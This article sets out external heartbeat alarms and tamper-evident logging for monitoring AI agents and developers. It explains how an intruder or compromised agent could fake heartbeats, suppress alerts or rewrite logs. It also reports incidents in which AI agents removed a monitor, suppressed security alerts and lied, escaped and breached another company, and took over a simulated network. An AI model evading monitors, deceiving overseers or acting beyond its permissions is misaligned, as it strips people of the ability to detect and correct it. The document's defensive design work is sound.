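The most detailed recent heartbeat design for AI agents is *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, October 2026), which proposes a common format for agents to report their condition to a status server. Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. If the server receives no report for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable", a label that agents cannot apply to themselves. In the proposal's example, the server marks an agent with a ten-second interval unreachable 25 seconds after its last report.

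The extra half-interval allows for late messages, so the rule amounts to k = 2. If each message independently has a 1% chance of being lost, an agent sending every ten seconds would cause about 315 false alarms a year. That is tolerable on a dashboard, where the label disappears as soon as the agent reports again, but far too many for an emergency desk outside the company.

ASP treats a hung agent separately, because its heartbeats may continue after its work has stopped. As with a watchdog, the agent should send its heartbeat from its main work loop. The heartbeat can also include a counter of completed steps, such as calls to a model or a tool. If a task is in progress and the counter doesn't rise for a set time, the server marks the agent "stalled". Tasks waiting for a person's approval don't count, and the time limit can differ between agents, since making a video takes longer than writing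 a paragraph.

A compromised agent is harder to catch because it can advance the counter too. Gosmar and colleagues write that it can send well-formed heartbeats and false reports indefinitely, and that no check of whether it is running will reveal this. Their design therefore accepts reports about an agent from other sources, including guardrail software, human operators and other agents. The server displays another agent's report of a problem next to that agent's own report that it is healthy. An agent cannot lift a quarantine imposed by a guardrail or an operator. The operator can also cancel the agent's credentials, after which the server rejects its messages and it soon becomes unreachable.

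The monitoring agents also send heartbeats. If one stops sending them, the proposal recommends restricting the agents it was watching until another monitor takes over. This rule would suit an AI developer's alarm because the loss of a monitor is itself enough to trigger a response.

ASP is a draft, and its optional safeguards against hung and compromised agents still need testing. It also leaves developer failure unsolved, because the organisation running the agents normally runs the status server as well. If that organisation goes offline, the server that would have detected the failure goes offline too. The server would need to send its own heartbeat to someone outside the organisation.

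### Why a captured developer can keep the heartbeat going

A heartbeat shows only that something with the right key is still transmitting. An intruder who controls the developer's machines can leave the heartbeat program running, even without knowing it exists, and the receiver will keep getting the normal signal. Similarly, the automatic horn at Hoxie kept the alerter from sounding while the crew slept. An alarm triggered by silence therefore works well when a developer is offline or destroyed, but poorly when it is compromised or unaware that something is wrong.

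Unpredictable challenges help a little against faked heartbeats. The receiver sends a new random number each time, and the sender has to sign it and return it promptly. This stops an intruder from storing a month of signed heartbeats and then destroying the servers unnoticed, because the stored messages won't match the new numbers. It doesn't stop an intruder who controls the signing machine. The method also requires a two-way connection, which some companies may be reluctant to allow into a secure network.

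A stronger requirement is that each heartbeat show the system is healthy, not just running, by carrying the latest result of a test that an incident should cause to fail. For example, a small program could try to reach a forbidden address from inside the training network, as the *Arctic-SWE* sandboxes do at startup, and the heartbeat would stop if the attempt succeeded. Hardware attestation could add evidence about which software is running. The test should run on an instrument that the developer's administrators cannot change.

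Several keyholders could also share control of the heartbeat, so that an intruder would have to compromise more than one of them. Suppose five people in different organisations each hold a key, and the receiver requires any three to sign once a day. If each is unavailable on 10% of days, independently of the others, fewer than three will sign on about 0.9% of days, which is about three false alarms a year. Requiring all five would cause a false alarm on 41% of days. Real absences cluster around holidays, so both figures are probably too low for late December. People can't sign every minute, so this arrangement works best as a slow check alongside a fast automatic one. The keyholders also need some way to learn about the developer's condition, or they will keep signing from habit.

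### Maintenance and deliberate shutdown

Every system sometimes goes offline for ordinary reasons. In ASP, an agent that is shutting down cleanly sends a message to deregister, and the server stops monitoring it. An outside alarm could not safely accept such a message from the developer alone, because an intruder could send it to switch off the alarm.

It is safer for the developer to book a maintenance window in advance, with approval from someone outside the company, and for the window to end automatically. The fixed end matters because maintenance can go wrong. The NSA said that one of its classified networks went offline on November 17 during scheduled routine maintenance. A receiver that had suspended its alarm until the work was finished would not have detected the failure. With a two-hour window, the alarm would have gone off two hours after the work began, plus the usual delay of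 a few minutes.

Deochake describes signing heartbeats in advance as another way to cover a planned disconnection. These heartbeats make an outage less disruptive, but they are risky for an alarm because they can keep arriving after the developer has failed. Deochake recommends keeping the supply short.

A developer can also test the alarm during maintenance. US rail crews must test the alerter before leaving the starting terminal by letting its timer run out and the brakes apply. A developer could likewise withhold its heartbeat at a time only a few people know, to check whether the receiver detects the missing signal and whether anybody calls.

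If a bankrupt developer's heartbeat signal stops, the receiver has to find out whether the models have stopped too or are still running on rented computers. The receiver should keep the case open until the cloud company confirms that it has switched off the machines, even if the developer sent a final message saying the shutdown was permanent.

### Alerting on silence or stopping on silence

An alerter first warns the driver and then stops the train. An AI alarm could just warn a person and leave any decision to them, or it could also shut something down.

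Deochake tested the second approach on a group of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each agent could use its tools only with a recent heartbeat signed by the agent that had launched it. After Deochake shut down the lead agent, five workers made another 48 tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then stopped. With ordinary one-hour access tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test and could have continued. In another test, Deochake planted an instruction telling an agent to ignore authentication errors. The agent kept trying, but all ten attempts failed. The scheme cannot detect misbehaviour, so somebody has to notice a problem and stop the lead agent. An intruder who steals the key that signs the heartbeats can also keep the workers going.

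How much an agent can do before its access expires depends on its speed. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a paper on withdrawing agents' permissions, gives the limit as the agent's rate of operations multiplied by the lifetime of its permission. At 100 calls a second, a one-minute permission allows 6,000 calls. The paper proposes permissions that expire after a fixed number of operations instead, so a faster agent reaches the limit sooner but cannot exceed it. The train rule does much the same with distance. Neither a time limit nor an operation limit recalls a job an agent has already handed to another system, a problem that *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses.

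Other researchers have proposed building a stop into the chips that run AI models. Under *offline licensing*, described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence unlocks a chip for a certain amount of work. When the licence runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "controllable pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt large AI projects.

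*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the mechanism. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling some essential operation. A circuit generates a random number, and an outside authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. The licence adds to the circuit's allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with every operation. While the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks the operation. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Including 10,000 circuits would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

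This design relies on silence because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to stolen chips in an unknown building with no internet connection. Lapsing licences would also stop a model that is still running after its developer has become insolvent and the staff have left. They could restrain a captured developer too, if the authoriser is outside the company and has some reason to stop signing. An authoriser that automatically renews licences for anyone who asks would also renew them for an intruder. It could instead require a healthy heartbeat before each renewal, so that a missing heartbeat would both raise the alarm and let the licence lapse.

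A fault in the licensing system could shut down chips that are working properly. That could take away a service that a hospital depends on, whereas a false alert leads only to an unnecessary phone call. Petrie warns that the chips would stop working permanently if someone destroyed all copies of the signing keys. Petrie's precautions include keeping backup keys in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. The signing rule protects against theft of a single key, but it also lets a few reluctant parties withhold licences. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

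Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken link or carry the licences in on a storage device. Chips with such licences would normally have kept running through every outage of November 2026. But a system that had escaped control could keep running for days after the authoriser stopped signing, which is far too long to contain a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A reasonable compromise is to alert people after a few minutes without a signal and stop the chips only after a few days, by which time somebody should have found out why the signal stopped.

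The alert could be in use much sooner than the stop. A heartbeat requires little more than a small program and a staffed desk, whereas Petrie expects new chips to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an earlier version of the stop that would use the chips' built-in software. It might be ready within a year on chips with the right security features, but a skilled attacker with physical access could defeat it more easily.

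## Keeping the alarm from failing with the system it watches

A second alarm protects against the first one breaking, but it helps less the more the two have in common, because a single power cut or stolen password can stop both. Engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect of such common-cause failures.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to assess backup safety equipment. Suppose an AI developer has two alert channels, each of which fails to deliver an alert with probability q. A share of those failures, written β (beta), comes from causes that stop both channels together, and the rest affect each channel separately. Both channels can then fail in two ways:

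1. A shared cause stops them both, with probability βq.
2. Two separate faults coincide, with probability ((1 − β)q)².

Adding the two gives a close approximation:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The table gives the results when each channel fails 10% of the time (q = 0.1). The last column adds a third channel, on the assumption that a shared cause stops all three.

| β | Shared cause | Coincidence | Both of two fail | All of three fail |
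|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.053 | 0.050 |

If two alert channels each lose one alert in ten and fail independently, only one alert in a hundred is lost by both. If half of each channel's failures have a shared cause, about one alert in 19 is still lost. The second channel then cuts the risk by slightly less than half, and a third makes almost no further difference.

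A less reliable device can therefore make a better backup. Suppose the second channel is a crude outside sensor that fails 30% of the time but shares nothing with the first. The probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is lower than for two good channels with β = 0.5.

It is hard to estimate β. Engineers in the process industries commonly assume a value between 1% and 10%, based on checklists and judgement as much as on failure records. Those values describe accidental failures, but an intruder who has found one alarm will probably look for the other. If the same administrator account controls both, β for that attack is close to 1.

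### Outages that disabled the warning or the repair

On February 28, 2017, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, entered part of a command incorrectly while investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the command removed too many servers from S3, a storage service that many other AWS services rely on. S3 stopped serving requests in the Northern Virginia region, a cluster of data centres.

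AWS has a public dashboard for telling customers about such problems. For two hours, staff could not update the status of individual services on it because the tool for editing it relied on S3. They posted on Twitter and in a banner on the dashboard instead. The individual entries presumably kept showing their old status.

AWS has since spread the editing tool across several regions, but monitoring can share other components with the systems it covers. AWS's monitoring, internal name system and authorisation services all run on one internal network (AWS, 2021). In July 2024, a problem in one internal component affected several services for almost seven hours, including those that run customers' programs and the one that collects those programs' logs, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event*. A customer whose alarm read those logs could have lost both the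 program and the alarm.

Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021 disabled the tools needed to repair it. According to Facebook (2021), someone issued a command during routine maintenance to check the capacity of the company's backbone, the network connecting its data centres. The command disconnected every data centre. A tool meant to stop dangerous commands had a bug and let this one through.

Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, were still running. When they lost contact with the data centres, they withdrew the routes other computers used to reach them, as Communications of the ACM describes. Many of the company's repair tools also needed those name servers. Facebook's "out-of-band" access, a separate way into its equipment for emergencies, was down as well. A subscriber to the NANOG mailing list for network operators asked whether this emergency access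 had depended on the same name servers. If it had, its separate cables would have been little help.

Staff could not easily get in to fix the problem because the company's security login ran on Facebook's own systems. Data Center Dynamics reports that employees were locked out of their offices during the seven-hour outage. The failure was easy to see from outside. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says it looked as if someone had pulled the cables from all the data centres at once. An outside receiver waiting for a heartbeat would have detected the failure within minutes, though it could not have distinguished a mistaken command from an attack.

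Less famous failures also suggest that monitoring deserves more scepticism than it gets. For *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) interviewed engineers about 15 software incidents. Automatic monitors caught nine of them, five of those late. People noticed the other six, all late. The engineers tended to choose memorable incidents, so the figures don't show how monitoring performs on an ordinary day. But an alarm has to work on the unusual days, and these are hard to reproduce in a test. The study found that tests often miss defects that appear only when several rare conditions coincide.

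### Separate safety systems in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants use two systems to deal with this problem. The control system runs the plant from minute to minute, for example by adjusting a valve to keep the level in a tank steady. The safety system has its own level sensor, controller and shut-off valve, and it acts only if the level gets dangerously high.

Suppose the control system's sensor sticks at a normal reading while the tank is filling. The control system keeps pumping, but the safety system's separate sensor still measures the true level, so the safety valve closes. If the two systems shared a sensor, the same fault would make both fail, however good the second controller was. Designers usually also make the safety valve fail-safe, so that it closes if it loses power or its signal.

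In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware that researchers later named Triton. The controllers were separate devices, but the intruders reached them through the plant's network. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and investigators then found the malware. If the malware had worked unnoticed, the intruders could have left the plant running without the controllers' protection.

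Triton shows that a separate safety system can itself be a target. It also shows the value of fail-safe design, because the attempt to interfere with the controllers caused a shutdown that people had to explain. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US government's October guidance on AI agents similarly recommends shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, and a check that monitors work before agents restart.

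### What an alert may share with the developer

Separate hardware, network, credentials and ownership are a good start, but an alarm that looks independent on paper can still share an important dependency with the system it watches. The table lists six likely ones. The tests are examples, and anyone running them should tell the receiver's supervisor beforehand.

| Dependency | How one failure could stop both | Test |
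|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | An outage stops the developer's servers and the alarm's server | Cut the alarm off from the developer's region, then send a test alert |
| Identity provider, the service that checks logins | An intruder with an administrator's account silences the alarm, or an outage locks out the people who read it | Lend a tester the developer's most powerful account and see whether the tester can change the alarm; then block the login service and see whether the receiver can still read alerts |
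| Software updates | The same faulty update breaks both | Send a harmless marked update through the developer's system and check that it never reaches the alarm |
| Network | A cut line or a failed name server blocks the alert | Disconnect the developer's internet line and name servers, then time a test alert |
| Staff | The people who must forward the alert are asleep, dismissed or busy with the incident | Send an unannounced alert at 3 a.m. on a public holiday and forbid the developer's staff to help |
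| AI model used as a monitor | The monitor makes the same mistakes as the model it watches | Show the same staged incidents to two monitors and count those that both miss |

Cloud regions are the easiest to check, because the alarm's operator knows where it rents its servers. The operator also has to ask its suppliers where they rent theirs, since a phone service that delivers the alert might run in the same region as the developer. In October 2025, one disruption in AWS's Northern Virginia region affected customers in three separate periods over more than 14 hours, according to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

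If the developer's systems and the alarm receive the same software update on the same day, a faulty update can stop both. Delaying the alarm's update by a week avoids this but leaves known security flaws unpatched, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to patch within hours. An operator with two alert channels could update one immediately and the other a day later, once the first has passed a test.

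An automatic alarm can still depend on staff and their working hours. In one incident in Sillito and Kutomi's study, a server's disk filled up because the engineer who had been clearing old files by hand left and nobody knew to continue. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside OpenAI's most advanced training, its monitoring system alerted people only during office hours. Those alerts were switched off for internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

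The AI model behind a monitor is the newest dependency on the list. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Two models with similar training may accept the same excuse. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 case, for instance, some monitors accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, the October guidance recommends several monitor models, ideally from different families. That should lower β, although models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

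Staged incidents can give a rough value for β. Suppose testers stage 1,000 incidents and each of two monitors misses 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both miss about ten of the same incidents. If they both miss 53, the formula gives a β of about 0.5, and the second monitor adds little. The result applies only to incidents like the staged ones, and an agent that tries to deceive both monitors could get past them more often.

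Testing whole alert channels this way takes too long. In 100 full drills, two channels that each fail 10% of the time would fail together about once if β were 0, twice if it were 0.1 and five times if it were 0.5. That many drills might reveal a β of 0.5 but could not reliably distinguish 0 from 0.1. A company that ran one drill every three months would need 25 years to finish them. It is more practical to trace the dependencies one by one and remove each shared part.

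### A monitor inside the developer's network

A test published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 1, 2026 makes it look unwise for a developer to keep its alarm on its own network and rely on ordinary security to protect it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes how two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in.

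AISI built the network with a security company, and the NCSC helped review its design. The network had separate zones for office work, management and research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection software. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone and let them choose how.

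In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Whoever has administrative control of a zone can usually stop programs and change settings on every machine in it, including any monitoring server that belongs to the zone.

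The test conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it worked poorly in the simulation.
- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud login services or real users.
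- A router error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login credentials.

The router error is a serious limitation for judging whether an outsider could break in, but it matters less for a developer's own agents, which may already be running inside the company's network. Disabled safeguards are also fairly realistic here, since the October guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

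The lack of defenders is a bigger problem for the comparison. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. AI developers have such teams, and OpenAI's responders stopped the agents that spread through its research systems in July. But good detection isn't guaranteed. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that when testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA broke into two critical infrastructure organisations, only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Working overnight could also help an agent, since one that started at 6 p.m. and took 15.4 hours would finish at about 9:25 the next morning, before many people had read the night's alerts.

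AISI did not ask the models to find or silence a monitor, so its result is only indirect evidence that they could. There is some direct evidence that agents interfere with monitoring when they have access to it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that one agent had removed a monitor and another had suppressed security alerts during coding tasks, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

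Outsiders may soon have similar tools. Haigh expects open-weight models to have comparable hacking skills during 2027. He also thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already compromise some British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

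NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises operators to design their controls expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws. For an alarm, this means assuming that an agent inside the network may eventually control anything the network's administrators control. A monitor inside the network can still give early warning if it sends alerts off-site immediately and an outside receiver detects when it stops reporting. At least one other alarm should observe from outside the developer's organization.

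### What separation costs

The main drawback of an outside alarm is that it has less context. OpenAI's own monitor can read a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the full record of its actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An outside sensor might have detected the connection just as quickly, but its operator would have had to ask OpenAI what the machine was doing.

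OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through its expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That result is less convincing than the September one, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, tested an earlier version over the summer and found gaps in its coverage and ways to avoid it. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says it has fixed most of these problems.

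A developer can keep this context by running a detailed monitor inside the system and a simple one outside it. The inside monitor would automatically copy its most serious alerts to the receiver. The outside monitor would check only a few facts, such as whether a supposedly offline machine was sending data. An intruder who silenced the inside monitor would still have to avoid detection by the outside one.

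The extra equipment costs money, and someone who doesn't report to the developer has to maintain it. Building the monitor into existing hardware may be cheaper. NVIDIA (2026), which sells AI chips, has published a reference design for monitoring agents continuously in hardware. Such a monitor could be harder for an agent to alter than ordinary software, but it would normally share a building, a power supply and perhaps administrators with the computers it monitors.

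Protection against tampering also makes repairs harder. When Facebook sent engineers to its data centres in 2021, the sites' physical security slowed them down. The company had also designed its routers to be hard to modify even with physical access, as Engadget reports. A sealed alarm would also be hard to repair if it broke during an emergency. A spare unit that an outside technician can swap in would be safer than a shortcut for opening the sealed one, because an intruder could also use the shortcut.

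An outside alarm gives intruders another way in. It sits beside sensitive systems and connects to the outside world, and its records might show which machines the developer considers most important. If one company supplied alarms to every AI developer, a break-in at that company could expose or silence all the alarms.

A one-way link removes much of this risk. Its hardware can send data out of the developer's building but cannot receive any, so nobody can use it to break in. But the receiver could not send random challenges to check that a heartbeat is fresh, and a technician would have to visit the site to install each update.

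## Proving that an alert is real and unaltered

Even when an alarm has its own power, network and owner, the receiver has to decide whether to believe its message. An intruder who cannot reach the alarm can still attack the message in transit or the log that explains it.

| Attack | Example | Main defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | An intruder sends a false all-clear | A digital signature | A thief who has the signing key can still forge messages |
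| Replay | An intruder records an "all well" message and sends it again the next day | A counter and a fresh random number | The receiver has to check both |
| Suppression | An intruder blocks the alert | An alarm for missing messages | The receiver does not learn what the message contained |
| Delay | An intruder holds the alert back for six hours | A signed time, or a deadline for replying | The alert still arrives late |
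| Deletion | An intruder erases the log entries behind the alert | Linked entries, with copies elsewhere | Without a full copy, the contents are lost |

Cryptography can show that an alert is genuine, but it cannot ensure that the alert arrives if, for example, a network cable is cut.

An intruder who controls the network might also let the regular heartbeats through and block only the alerts. To prevent this, the alarm can encrypt both, make them the same length and send them on the same schedule. To stop an alert, the intruder then has to block everything, and the silence sets off the receiver's timer. An alert may have to wait for the next heartbeat, so the interval between heartbeats should be short.

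### A signed message, step by step

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The alarm keeps the private key, which creates signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them.

1. The receiver sends the alarm a random number it has never used before, such as 583920.
2. The alarm writes a message containing its identity, the next counter value (1,042), the random number, the time and its reading.
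3. The alarm computes a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and signs the hash with its private key.
4. The receiver computes the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. The receiver checks that the random number is the one it just sent, that the counter has risen by one and that the time is recent.

If someone changes "connection found" to "no connection", the message fails the check in step 4. A recording of an old message passes step 4, because its signature is genuine, but fails step 5. If message 1,043 arrives straight after 1,041, the gap shows that 1,042 went missing.

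The alarm should send an urgent alert at once, with a counter and a time, rather than wait for the receiver to send a random number as a challenge. The receiver can send its challenge afterwards. The time matters more over a one-way link, where the receiver can't send a challenge. An intruder could hold back message 1,042 and everything after it, then release them in order hours later, and every counter would be correct. Only the signed times would reveal the delay, so the alarm needs its own clock that the developer's network can't reset. It also has to store the counter through a power cut, or its first messages after a restart would look like replays.

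### A log that shows edits

In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new reading and keeps the last two digits. Each reading is the number of megabytes that left a machine in one hour.

| Entry | Reading | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
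|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 85 | 12 | 7 × 12 + 85 = 169 | 69 |
| 3 | 14 | 69 | 7 × 69 + 14 = 497 | 97 |

Suppose an intruder changes the 85 to 15 to hide a transfer. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now 99, but entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 69, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. The intruder can repair this by rewriting entry 3 too, because the hash function is public. The log is then consistent, but its last fingerprint is 07 instead of 97 (7 × 99 + 14 = 707). An outsider who kept a copy of the 97 can tell that somebody changed the log.

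Deleting entries from the end of the log takes less work. If the intruder deletes entry 3, the first two entries still match, and the log looks as if it stopped an hour earlier. Again, only a copy of the last fingerprint or the entry count, stored elsewhere, reveals the deletion.

An alarm could send the log's latest fingerprint to a receiver outside the company with every heartbeat, which adds little data. With one heartbeat a minute, an intruder could rewrite only about the last minute of the log unnoticed. The receiver could prove that older entries were missing but could not restore them from a fingerprint, so the most important entries need a full copy outside the company.

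### Tests of a recorder for AI agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* adds two layers to a hash chain. It groups entries into batches of 100, each with its own fingerprint, and publishes those fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that the operator cannot rewrite. The researchers generated artificial logs of agents' actions, such as file edits and database queries, and tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, including the last two entries. The table shows how often each version revealed the tampering.

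| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain with batches | Batches published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different people different logs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain raised no false alarms and missed edits and deletions only at the final entry, which has no later entry to reveal the change. Two conflicting logs can each be internally consistent, so detecting the conflict requires a fingerprint that everyone can see.

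These perfect scores come from scripted attacks and depend on whoever checks the log having untouched fingerprints to compare it with. They show that the design works as intended, but are weaker evidence of how it would fare against a skilled intruder.

The recorder needs little time or storage. A typical action took about 48 microseconds to record, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one action in a hundred took 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder was preparing a fingerprint for publication. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one action a second, an intruder could tamper with a batch during the 100 seconds it takes to fill. Batches of ten would shorten this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-cost network to about $23.

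The paper lists six limits:

- The recorder misses any action that bypasses it.
- Nobody can trust entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine.
- A published fingerprint is of little use if the entries themselves are lost.
- The recorder does not capture what happens inside the model or messages that agents exchange by other routes.
- If the blockchain is unavailable, the period open to tampering grows.
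- An operator can deliberately delay publication, so somebody has to watch for gaps.

The first two limits matter most if the developer is compromised. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that an intruder who controls the logging software could record a harmless event in place of the real one, and the chain would then protect the false record. The paper proposes a design but does not test it. It suggests publishing fingerprints of high-risk events, such as changes to an agent's permissions and uses of outside tools, individually or immediately. Routine messages could wait for the next batch.

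### What attestation proves

Hardware attestation helps to establish whether the software that wrote a message was the right software. Sokolov follows an internet standard that assigns the work to different parties:

- **Measuring:** As the computer starts, its startup software hashes each program before running it, and a security chip stores the results.
- **Signing:** The chip signs a report of those hashes together with a fresh random number from whoever asked for it.
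- **Checking:** An independent verifier compares the hashes with the expected values and uses the chip maker's records to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
- **Acting:** The receiver gets the verifier's result and decides what to do.

Sokolov linked this report to an agent's own record by including a hash of the agent's result in the data the chip signs. In a small experiment, an unmodified system passed verification. When Sokolov changed the hash representing the AI model, the signature was still valid, but the verifier found the mismatch. The verifier also rejected an old report sent in reply to a new challenge and a forged result attached to a genuine report.

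The experiment ran on a software imitation of the security chip, so it tested the protocol but not the security of any hardware. The verifier was a simplified stand-in, and the agent's record was artificial. Sokolov also used a placeholder hash instead of measuring a real model file. Not every company's systems currently take that measurement.

That step would help outsiders after an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists proving a model's version as an unsolved problem for investigators who can see only the model's inputs and outputs. A company can update a model without announcing it, so the model that investigators test may not be the one that caused the incident.

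Even flawless attestation cannot prove that a sensor's input is true. If someone moves a network sensor to an unused cable, the correct program on a genuine chip will sign a report of no traffic, and every check will pass. The receiver could guard against this by sending a small amount of marked traffic through the real cable at random times and checking that the sensor records it. A second sensor that measures something else, such as power use, would also help. Hashes taken at startup also cannot reveal an intruder who exploits a flaw in the program after it has loaded, because the hashes do not change.

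### Enclosures that erase their keys

Someone with physical access could bypass the software by opening the device and copying its private key. Tamper-evident hardware only reveals such an attack to an inspector. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* contrasts tamper-evident hardware with tamper-responding hardware, which responds automatically, for example by deleting its keys.

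Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-responding enclosure with a processor that checks how the chip is used. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the chip's secrets, including the key that signs its reports. The detection circuit would be self-contained so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An alarm needs the same precaution, because an intruder who could trigger the erasure remotely could silence every alarm at once.

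*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how this could work. In one design, a fine conductive mesh runs through the enclosure's walls, and a circuit measures the mesh's resistance. A drill or saw breaks the mesh and changes the resistance, which triggers the response. A battery keeps the circuit running when the main power is off. Another design derives the key from the electrical properties of the enclosure itself, so damage to the walls makes the key unrecoverable. This design needs no battery. A stronger response would also destroy the chip with a surge of voltage or a thin layer of heat-producing material.

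Erasing the key keeps it from a thief, but the device can no longer sign anything, including a warning that somebody has opened it. An outside party therefore has to treat a missing signature as a warning. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send frequent heartbeats for this purpose.

Some hardware of this kind is already on sale. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still thought attackers working for a state could probably defeat the best available enclosures.

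AI chips are harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through but keep probes out. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, existing protections have had little testing on chips like these. False alarms could also be a problem in large clusters. If each of 10,000 chips wrongly detected tampering once in ten years, almost three a day would erase their keys.

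Petrie and Aarne want enclosures ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that if manufacturers instead build the protection into the chips, protected chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected ones in frontier AI development.

An outside alarm can be built before protected AI chips are available. A small instrument that measures network traffic gives off little heat, so its maker could seal it much more easily than an AI chip.

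### How nuclear inspectors monitor other people's plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Many of its instruments run without an inspector present, in plants the agency does not own. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) describes monitors built at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States for such inspections. The designers treat the plant's operator as an adversary, because the monitors' messages have to cross the operator's site. An alarm in an AI developer's building would be in much the same position.

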